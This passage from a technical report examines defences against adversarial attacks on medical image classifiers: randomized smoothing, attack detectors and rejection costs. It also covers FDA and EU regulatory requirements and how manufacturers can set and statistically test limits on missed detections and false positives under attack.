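| Robust accuracy | 84.5% | 85.4% |

The attack brings the two groups of scores closer together, so more images are hard to classify, and training then favours the larger group. Robust accuracy rises by about one percentage point, but the defended classifier misses more disease both with and without an attack. In this example, resetting the threshold would undo the harm completely. In a real network, training also changes which image features affect the scores, so a new threshold may not be enough.

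The same 2023 proof shows that, under stated conditions, training with a different perturbation budget for each class moves errors from one class to the other, on both clean and attacked images. A developer who cares most about missed detections could use this to reduce them while accepting more false positives. *GF-Score* (2026) lists six other training methods meant to even out protection across classes, and gives a way to measure each class's certified robustness in a trained model without retraining it or running attacks.

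### Randomized smoothing

The defences above can be tested only against known attacks. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image can alter the share of copies given each label only by a limited amount, so it can't change the result if the majority is large enough.

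The certified radius is the largest change, measured by ℓ2 distance, that provably can't alter the answer:

certified radius = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, p_B is the share that receive the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier calls 90% of the copies malignant and 10% benign, the radius is 0.64. The program can test only a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious estimate of each share, and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence. If the vote is too close, the program gives no answer, and a person has to read the image.

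Xin and colleagues adapted this method to account for some errors being more harmful than others. Their cost-sensitive certified radius uses the most common harmful wrong answer in place of the runner-up. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of a melanoma image correctly, 35% as another skin cancer and 5% as a harmless mole. The ordinary radius is 0.16, because an attacker only has to make the other cancer the most common answer. If mistaking one cancer for another is treated as harmless, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.47.

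The new radius doesn't help a classifier that chooses only between disease and normal. Each image has only one possible wrong answer, so the two radii are the same, as Xin and colleagues' theorem implies. Any improvement has to come from training. Their training method, Margin-CS, penalises small certified radii on training images and lets developers apply the penalty more widely to images whose misclassification is more serious.

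### The skin-lesion test

Xin and colleagues' skin-lesion test, which had a cost ratio of 10 to 1, used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs. They certified results against changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. The eight training methods had similar accuracy, at most 83.2%, but their recall (sensitivity) ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%. The method with the second-highest accuracy had the lowest recall, missing 99.2% of malignant lesions.

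Such a method can still be accurate because only 1,627 of the 10,015 lesions (16.2%) count as malignant. (The appendix lists the larger malignant class, with 1,113 images, as "Dermatofibroma", evidently a slip for melanoma, since the list includes dermatofibroma twice and omits melanoma.) If the test set has the same mix, a program that called every lesion benign would be 83.8% accurate, better than all eight methods.

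Margin-CS certified 34.4% of "sensitive" images and had a robust cost of 1.17. The 34.4% covers malignant images only, while the robust cost is an average over all test images. If the cost were averaged over malignant images alone, the 65.6% without a certificate would make it 6.56. Averaged over all test images, those uncertified images contribute 10 × 0.162 × 0.656, or about 1.06, which leaves about 0.11 for benign images.

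This allows a separate limit on each error. The missed-detection rate under attack is at most the share of malignant images without a certificate, and the remaining cost gives a similar limit for false positives. In the table, both false-positive columns are estimates that assume the test set has the same mix as the full collection. The "noise only" method trains on noisy images and adds no other technique, and SmoothMix and MACER are earlier methods that ignore costs.

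| Method | Missed detections, clean | False positives, clean | Missed detections under attack, at most | False positives under attack, at most | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 85.0% | 3% | 88.2% | 15% | 1.56 |
| SmoothMix | 99.2% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 6% | 1.66 |
| MACER | 75.0% | 5% | 78.9% | 15% | 1.41 |
| Margin-CS | 58.7% | 7% | 65.6% | 12% | 1.17 |
| Call every lesion benign | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.62 |
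| Call every lesion malignant | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.84 |

Margin-CS has the lowest weighted error of the eight methods, but calling every lesion malignant would give a lower one. Four of the eight have a higher weighted error than calling every lesion benign. Margin-CS could still be useful where cancer is less common. If a missed cancer counts 10 times as much as a false positive, Margin-CS's error rates on unattacked images give it a lower weighted error than either of those rules when between about 2% and 14% of lesions are malignant.

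The smoothed classifier misses 58.7% of malignant lesions on clean images, and an attack within the certified size can add at most 7 percentage points, so most of its missed detections are not caused by such attacks. Readers can't tell how many of the clean misses are due to smoothing, because the figures for an ordinary network are impossible. Xin and colleagues report a precision of 3.4% and a recall of 39.3% for that network, which would mean it flagged about 18,800 lesions in a collection of 10,015. They may have swapped the two numbers.

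The certified changes are also very small. Xin and colleagues describe the images as typically cropped to 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a quarter of one brightness level (1/255). An attack that changes every value by its full budget of 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 4.1, eight times the certified limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

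Margin-CS can reduce errors in one class while increasing them in another. Xin and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs, penalising only the misclassification of cats. Compared with MACER, Margin-CS cut errors on clean cat photographs from 40.1% to 11.1%, but raised the share of dogs classified as cats from 13.6% to 44.3%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the cost matrix gave that error no weight. A hospital that gave false positives no weight could similarly see more healthy patients classified as ill.

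### Detecting and rejecting attacked images

A detector is meant to recognise attacked images so that the hospital can withhold the classifier's result. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector adds a little random noise to the image and checks how much the classifier's score changes. Noise barely affects the score of a clean image, but it disrupts a computed perturbation, so the score of an attacked image tends to move back towards its value before the attack. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images.

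Across three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks, the detector flagged an average of 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified before the attack. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included them for one network on chest X-rays, detection fell to 86.1%, while the false positive rate stayed the same. The 13.9% that the detector missed didn't necessarily all cause errors, because this test included failed attacks, which do less harm.

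Leaving out images where the network's confidence in the correct answer was lower raised detection to 98.0% and reduced false flags to 1.8%, but it excluded 195 of the 624 X-rays. An attacker, such as the dishonest dermatologist, could choose these borderline images.

Most of the detector's flags are false if attacks are rare, as with the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacked, the detector flags about 9 of them and about 300 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged images were attacked.

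Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that an attack resistant to noise is hard to create, and their conclusion mentions an "inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they report no attempt to craft one. Their test also made detection easier, because the iterative attacks stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, leaving the score just past the threshold, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could continue for more steps, or compute the perturbation on many noisy copies at once so that it still works after the detector adds noise. SmoothAdv, one of the training methods Xin and colleagues compare, computes perturbations in this second way. Until someone tries such attacks on the detector, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

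The results also don't show whether the detector catches disease-to-normal attacks as often as normal-to-disease ones. A tester should report what share of attacked images and what share of clean images the detector flags, separately for diseased and normal images.

### What a rejected image costs

Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, propose a risk measure that charges for false flags:

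risk = (clean images accepted but misclassified + clean images rejected + attacked images accepted but misclassified) / N

Rejecting an attacked image carries no penalty. Each of the three terms can have its own weight, but Li and colleagues set all the weights to 1, so a rejected clean image, a missed disease and a false alarm count equally.

They tested the measure on 1,000 clean retinal scans and an attacked copy of each, and their figures fit an N of 1,000. For a network with ordinary training, the attack caused 885 errors and there were another 80 on clean images, for a risk of 0.965. Adding a detector lowered this only to 0.892. The detector helped most with a network that Li and colleagues had trained on attacked images, some of which had no doctors' labels. When they doubled the attack budget, the detector lowered this network's risk from 0.912 to 0.450. At the original budget, the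 network already resisted most attacks, and the detector lowered the risk only from 0.223 to 0.215.

These results are based on the assumption that half of all images are attacked. At a lower attack rate, rejected clean images would make up more of the risk, and the detector might increase the total risk. Li and colleagues don't report how many clean images they rejected, so readers can't calculate the attack rate at which that would happen.

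A hospital can choose how much weight to give a rejection. Suppose Model A screens 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, a missed detection counts as much as 20 false alarms, and 1 image in 1,000 is attacked in each class. The attacks then add expected harm equal to about 2 false alarms. A detector with a false-flag rate of 3% sends about 300 clean images to a radiologist. If each extra reading counts as a tenth of a false alarm, the readings add the equivalent of 30 false alarms, about 15 times as much as the attacks. The attack rate would have to be at least 1.6% for the detector's benefit against attacks to outweigh the extra readings. The radiologist would also correct about 30 ordinary errors among those 300 images, but the hospital could get much the same benefit by having 300 random images read again.

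If nobody reads the rejected images, the hospital must assign them a default result, which an attacker can exploit. If rejected images count as normal, an attacker can hide a cancer by triggering the detector. If they count as diseased, triggering the detector on a healthy patient's image causes a false alarm.

A detector can also look better than adversarial training if the evaluation ignores what happens to patients whose images are rejected. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two defences on cancer images, half of them clean and half attacked, with a perturbation budget of 0.004, or about one brightness level.

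| Images | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.58% | 75.63% | 75.76% | 77.59% |
| Mammograms | 50.18% | 76.43% | 66.61% | 70.36% |
| Brain MRI | 50.00% | 74.07% | 87.88% | 79.99% |

On mammograms, the detector's 76.43% accuracy covers only clean images. The calculation leaves out attacked images that the detector rejected, and it rejected all of them. The figure is almost ten points higher than the one for adversarial training, but half the images were attacked, so only about 38% of all images received a correct result with the detector, compared with 67% under adversarial training. The detector is the better choice for mammograms only if someone reads the rejected images promptly and well.

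Joel and colleagues counted wrongly rejected clean images as errors. They also found that detectors missed more attacks when the perturbations were small, although these attacks changed fewer results. Like Li and colleagues, they don't separate missed cancers from false alarms, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison, measuring each error rate separately, before choosing a defence.

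## Meeting medical-device rules and setting a pass limit

Regulators in the United States and the European Union require manufacturers to protect medical devices against attackers, but their rules set no maximum rate for missed detections or false positives under attack. Manufacturers have to choose and justify their own limits.

### What US law requires

The US exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption excludes software intended to analyse a medical image, such as an image classifier, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains. Most classifiers will also fall under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to applications for new devices since 29 March 2023.

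Section 524B covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device with a USB port as able to connect, even if the manufacturer never intended that use. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that companies whose products have only one USB port are often surprised by the depth of the agency's questions.

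The manufacturer of a cyber device must give FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. These include releasing regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and releasing updates as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. A manufacturer that neglects these processes or updates commits a prohibited act under the same law.

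Section 524B doesn't specify whether a classifier has an unacceptable vulnerability if small perturbations can fool it. If this counts as one, the manufacturer may not be able to fix it quickly. Manufacturers can often correct a coding mistake without affecting any diagnosis, but making a network more resistant usually means retraining it. Retraining also changes the error rates on clean images, so the manufacturer has to validate the classifier again before releasing the update.

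### What FDA recommends on cybersecurity

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as a minor update to match a new regulation on quality management. The guidance is not binding, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that it does not require any specific technical measures.

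The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit. Mirsky and colleagues showed that an intruder could do this when they intercepted a CT scan on its way to the archive. A manufacturer that follows the recommendation can't exclude altered images from its threat model on the grounds that the hospital has a firewall.

The agency also wants a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. For an image classifier, these would include an intruder altering every scan in the archive and a universal perturbation that works on most images.

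FDA's advice on later changes to a device is less helpful. FDA considers an algorithm change unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connectivity stay the same, and it asks for less documentation in such cases. Retraining a network could fit that description, yet it can greatly change how well the network resists attacks, as the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks shows. A manufacturer should therefore repeat its attack tests whenever it retrains the classifier, even if FDA doesn't ask for the results.

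### The draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) deals more directly with classifiers. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they chose any operating threshold, describe performance at different thresholds, and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If hospitals can change the threshold, manufacturers should explain in the labelling when to do so. A tester would then have to run the attacks at each available setting, since a classifier that passes at a threshold of 0.2 may miss far more disease at 0.5.

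The draft also covers robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". A new scanner would be one such change, but good results on its images do not show that the classifier can resist an attack.

When a doctor makes the final decision, FDA looks at how well the doctor and the device perform together. It says reader studies, which compare doctors' results with and without the device, typically provide the main evidence for such imaging software. A manufacturer could add attacked images to such a study to learn how many of the resulting errors radiologists correct.

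The FDA lists "model evasion", its term for altering inputs so that a model misclassifies them, among the cybersecurity threats to AI devices. It suggests adversarial training and strict checks on input data as possible defences. It warns that adversarial training may reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. They could do so by reporting the rates of missed detections and false positives, with and without an attack, before and after the training.

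The draft is weakest in its list of minimum security tests, which contains only fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to software to see whether it fails, but an adversarially altered mammogram is a valid image file. Random pixel changes can't replace a computed attack either, because their effects mostly cancel out. Penetration testers try to break into the system, and might reach the image archive without attacking the classifier. A manufacturer could run both tests and still not know the classifier's rate of missed detections or false positives under attack.

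FDA reviewers may ask for more than the minimum. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, though the firm's examples concern training data and privacy rather than altered images.

The draft's future is uncertain. FDA put a final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. The agency publishes guidances on this list only as resources permit, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. In January 2026, the FDA commissioner previewed plans to eliminate at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidances but did not name them, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). That month, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

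FDA has issued two newer documents, but neither replaces the January 2025 draft. FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* lists an August 2025 guidance on plans for changing AI devices after authorisation. In August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), which sets no current expectations (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A manufacturer can use the draft as a guide to what reviewers may ask, but should check before submitting an application whether FDA has finalised or withdrawn it.

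### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, binds anyone who sells a medical device in the EU. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art in risk management, information security and testing. They must also specify the IT security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access, but the regulation does not mention adversarial perturbations. Software that informs a diagnosis generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent "notified body" must assess it before sale.

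As adopted, the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and control attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err, and it names adversarial examples. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe the metrics or prohibit a single figure that combines missed detections with false positives.

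Article 9 requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Manufacturers must therefore set a pass limit before the test, but EU law does not specify the number.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. In December 2025, in a separate revision of the device rules, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a section of the Act's annex where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. Manufacturers should check the current text of that annex before planning around Article 15.

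### Why security risk depends on exploitability

Device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. For a part that wears out, the manufacturer can estimate the probability of harm from past failures.

Past attacks are a much worse guide to future attacks than past wear failures are to future ones, because attackers look for weaknesses and one published method can make an untried attack easy. There is also no documented series of attacks on medical image classifiers to learn from. A manufacturer that multiplied the harm by a past frequency of zero would wrongly conclude that there was no risk.

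FDA recommends assessing exploitability, or how readily someone could use a weakness, instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption for the device's whole life. FDA also says that if a penetration tester has exploited a weakness, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

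A classifier's exploitability depends mainly on what an attacker needs. A classifier is more exploitable if an attack works with a surrogate network and a perturbation of 2/255 than if it requires a copy of the weights and visible changes to the image. The error rate under attack is also part of the assessment because it measures how often an attacker who meets these requirements will succeed.

Exploitability alone doesn't show which weakness to fix first when two are equally easy to exploit but only one offers anyone a profit. A hospital deciding how much to spend on protection still has to assume an attack rate. A pass limit doesn't require that assumption, because it applies to images that someone has already attacked.

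Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of a harm must list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate the risk. Several other standards help connect security with patient safety or describe how to test a network.

| Standard | Subject | Use in a test under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AAMI CR34971 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Identifying hazards specific to AI |
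| AAMI SW96 and TIR57 | Managing security risk in medical devices | Passing security findings to the safety assessment |
| AAMI CR515 | Threats to machine-learning devices | Building the threat model |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security work throughout the life of health software | Planning and documenting security tests |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Choosing between tests and mathematical proofs |

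The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) is a US standards body. Hogan Lovells report that AAMI's CR515, published in 2025 and recognised by FDA, supplements SW96 and lists 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion.

The link between security and safety matters because a defence can make a classifier more dangerous in ordinary use. The FDA asks manufacturers to ensure that a measure against one kind of risk doesn't create another. For example, lowering the operating threshold can reduce missed detections under attack but increase false positives on clean images. A security team that measured only missed detections under attack would consider the change a success.

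ISO 14971 and the ISO/IEC 24029 documents set no numerical limit for missed detections or false positives under attack, and Hogan Lovells mention none in CR515. The lack of a set limit is reasonable, since one suited to a classifier that sorts scans for a radiologist could be far too loose for one that works alone. But it also lets two manufacturers of similar products apply very different limits, and a buyer told only that both products passed can't tell which is safer.

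### Deriving the two limits

The risk management file, which manufacturers keep under ISO 14971, should contain what is needed to derive a limit. For each type of error, the manufacturer decides how likely an attacked patient may be to suffer a given harm. It then estimates how often that error leads to the harm:

limit on the error rate under attack = acceptable chance of harm to an attacked patient / chance that the error causes the harm

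The screening classifier works alone on negative results. Suppose its manufacturer accepts at most a 10% chance that a cancer patient whose image is attacked comes to serious harm from a missed detection, and clinicians expect 40% of missed cancers to cause serious harm before the next screening round. The classifier may then miss at most 0.10/0.40, or 25%, of cancers in attacked images. The 10% and 40% figures are invented for this example.

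For false positives, the harm might be an unnecessary biopsy. The European screening figures given earlier imply that roughly 15% of women with a false positive had a biopsy because of it. If the manufacturer accepts a 3% chance of an unnecessary biopsy for a healthy patient whose image is attacked, the limit on the false-positive rate is 0.03/0.15, or 20%.

The manufacturer has to define each limit for a specific attacker and perturbation budget, since no useful classifier could meet both limits at every budget. In this example, both limits apply to white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255. The manufacturer could set stricter limits for attacks that might affect thousands of patients at once.

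The acceptable chances of harm are judgements, and a manufacturer has an interest in setting them high. A hospital can check the resulting limits by calculating the expected harm, measured in false alarms. Suppose 10,000 patients are screened at 1% prevalence and a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms. If attackers altered every image, a classifier exactly at both limits would cause harm equal to 2,480 false alarms, with 500 from missed cancers and 1,980 from false alarms. Recalling nobody would cause harm equal to 2,000. If both error rates were 10% on unaltered images, the classifier would remain better than recalling nobody until attackers altered about 63% of images in each class. A hospital that considered such an attack plausible would want stricter limits.

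A single limit on robust accuracy can't replace separate limits on missed detections and false positives, because Models A and B would either both pass or both fail. A limit on missed detections alone isn't enough either, because a classifier that called every image diseased would pass.

The missed-detection and false-positive rates on clean images also need limits. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass the attack tests with a defence that causes more mistakes in routine use than attacks would.

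### A result of 19% that fails a 25% limit

Under attack, Model B missed 19 of 100 diseased images. That is below the 25% limit, but another 100 images could easily have given a different result. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 13% to 28%. Model B fails because the interval extends above 25%, so the test has not shown that the model meets the limit.

The upper end of the interval is the right figure to compare with the limit because the manufacturer is claiming that the classifier is safe enough. If the tester used the observed rate instead, a classifier whose true rate was slightly above 25% would pass nearly half the time.

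With 100 diseased images, the limit allows at most 16 misses, because the upper bound is 24.4% at 16 misses and 25.5% at 17. A classifier with a true missed-detection rate of 25% would have about a 2% chance of passing.

A small test can also fail a good classifier. A classifier with a true miss rate of 15% would fail about a third of the time on 100 images. With 300 images, the limit allows 60 misses, and the same classifier would pass about 99% of the time. If Model B missed the same 19% of 300 images (57 misses), it would pass, because its upper bound would be 23.8%.

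The false-positive limit is even harder to meet with 100 images. It allows 12 false positives, and a classifier with a 10% false-positive rate before the attack would already have about 10. With 1,000 normal images, which a screening programme could easily supply, the limit allows 175. FDA asks manufacturers to justify their sample sizes, and they can do so with a calculation like this one.

Model B fails the 20% limit by a wide margin, with 64 false positives in 100. Model A also fails on both missed detections and false positives. Its 19 false positives are below the limit, but the upper bound on its false-positive rate is again 28%.

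A pass applies only to the attacks in the test, however many images the tester uses. If mathematical proofs can show that the classifier detects disease in an image under every attack up to a certified size, the manufacturer can count each diseased image without such a proof as a miss. Applying the 25% limit to that count would cover all attacks up to that size.

### Fixing the limit before the test

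FDA asks manufacturers to specify success criteria in advance and justify them clinically. Without a limit set in advance, a manufacturer might see 19 misses in 100 and then decide that 30% is a reasonable limit. FDA also asks manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, so that nobody can adjust the model to suit the test.

The manufacturer could change the result without changing the limit, for example by halving the perturbation budget, stopping the attack after ten steps, or counting images instead of patients. The test plan should therefore fix the operating threshold, the budgets, the attacks and their settings, the number of images in each class, and the rule for combining a patient's images. It should also fix the type of interval. A one-sided 95% bound for Model B would be 26%, which still fails but is closer to the limit.

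If the list of attacks is completely fixed, testers can't add a more effective attack when they discover during the test that a defence is hiding the gradient. The plan can instead set a minimum list that testers may add to but not shorten. Because an image counts as an error if any attack succeeds, adding attacks can't lower the measured rates or help the manufacturer obtain a pass.

A manufacturer whose classifier fails may want to add test images until it passes. Each extra check of the results gives an unsafe classifier another chance to pass by luck, so the test plan should either forbid adding images or schedule the checks in advance and correct for their repetition. A retrained classifier needs new test images, because the failures on the old ones will have influenced the retraining.

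No such correction is needed when a classifier must meet both limits, because an unsafe classifier is less likely to pass two tests by luck than one. But a good classifier is also more likely to fail at least one, which is another reason to use enough images.

### What the test report should contain

No law prescribes a format for reporting these tests. To judge the result or repeat the test, a reader would need:

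- the version of the classifier, any difference from the version on sale, the operating threshold and how the manufacturer chose it
- the number and source of diseased and normal images, the reference standard, and the rule for combining several images of one patient
- the threat model, including the attacker's knowledge, the point of access and the perturbation budget as a share of the brightness range
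- each attack's settings, any changes made to defeat a defence, and the checks for a weak attack
- both error rates with and without an attack, as counts with confidence intervals, at every budget
- the limits, the date when the manufacturer fixed them, their basis in the risk file, and whether the classifier met each one
- the expected cost at the hospital's prevalence for a range of cost ratios
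- results for important groups of patients and types of scanner
- the testers' names or roles, their independence from the developers, and the duration of the test
- any failure the manufacturer has not fixed, with its reasons and plans

FDA's recommendations already cover much of this list, but in separate documents. For penetration tests, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside company did the testing, FDA also asks for its original report. In the draft guidance on AI devices, FDA asks for confidence intervals, results by subgroup and an account of any differences between the tested and released versions. A manufacturer could follow both sets of recommendations in a single report on its adversarial-attack tests.

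Guidelines for scientific papers cover ordinary diagnostic results better than results under attack. Under STARD, the main checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, authors should explain their threshold, state whether they chose it in advance, and tabulate the test's results against the reference standard. An AI version, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, also includes an item on robustness or sensitivity analysis. Neither checklist has an item for error rates under deliberate attack, so authors can follow every item without testing their classifier against one.

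Papers on attacks tend to have the opposite fault. They describe the attack in detail but leave out the table of results by true diagnosis that STARD would require. Adding that table would take very little space. For Model B, it would look like this:

| | Called diseased | Called normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 diseased images, clean | 90 | 10 |
| 100 diseased images, attacked | 81 | 19 |
| 100 normal images, clean | 10 | 90 |
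| 100 normal images, attacked | 64 | 36 |

A reader can use these eight counts to calculate both error rates with and without an attack, their confidence intervals, the attack success rate in each direction and the robust accuracy. A hospital can then add its own prevalence, cost ratio and assumed attack rates to estimate the expected cost. It can also apply stricter limits if it thinks the manufacturer's are too loose.
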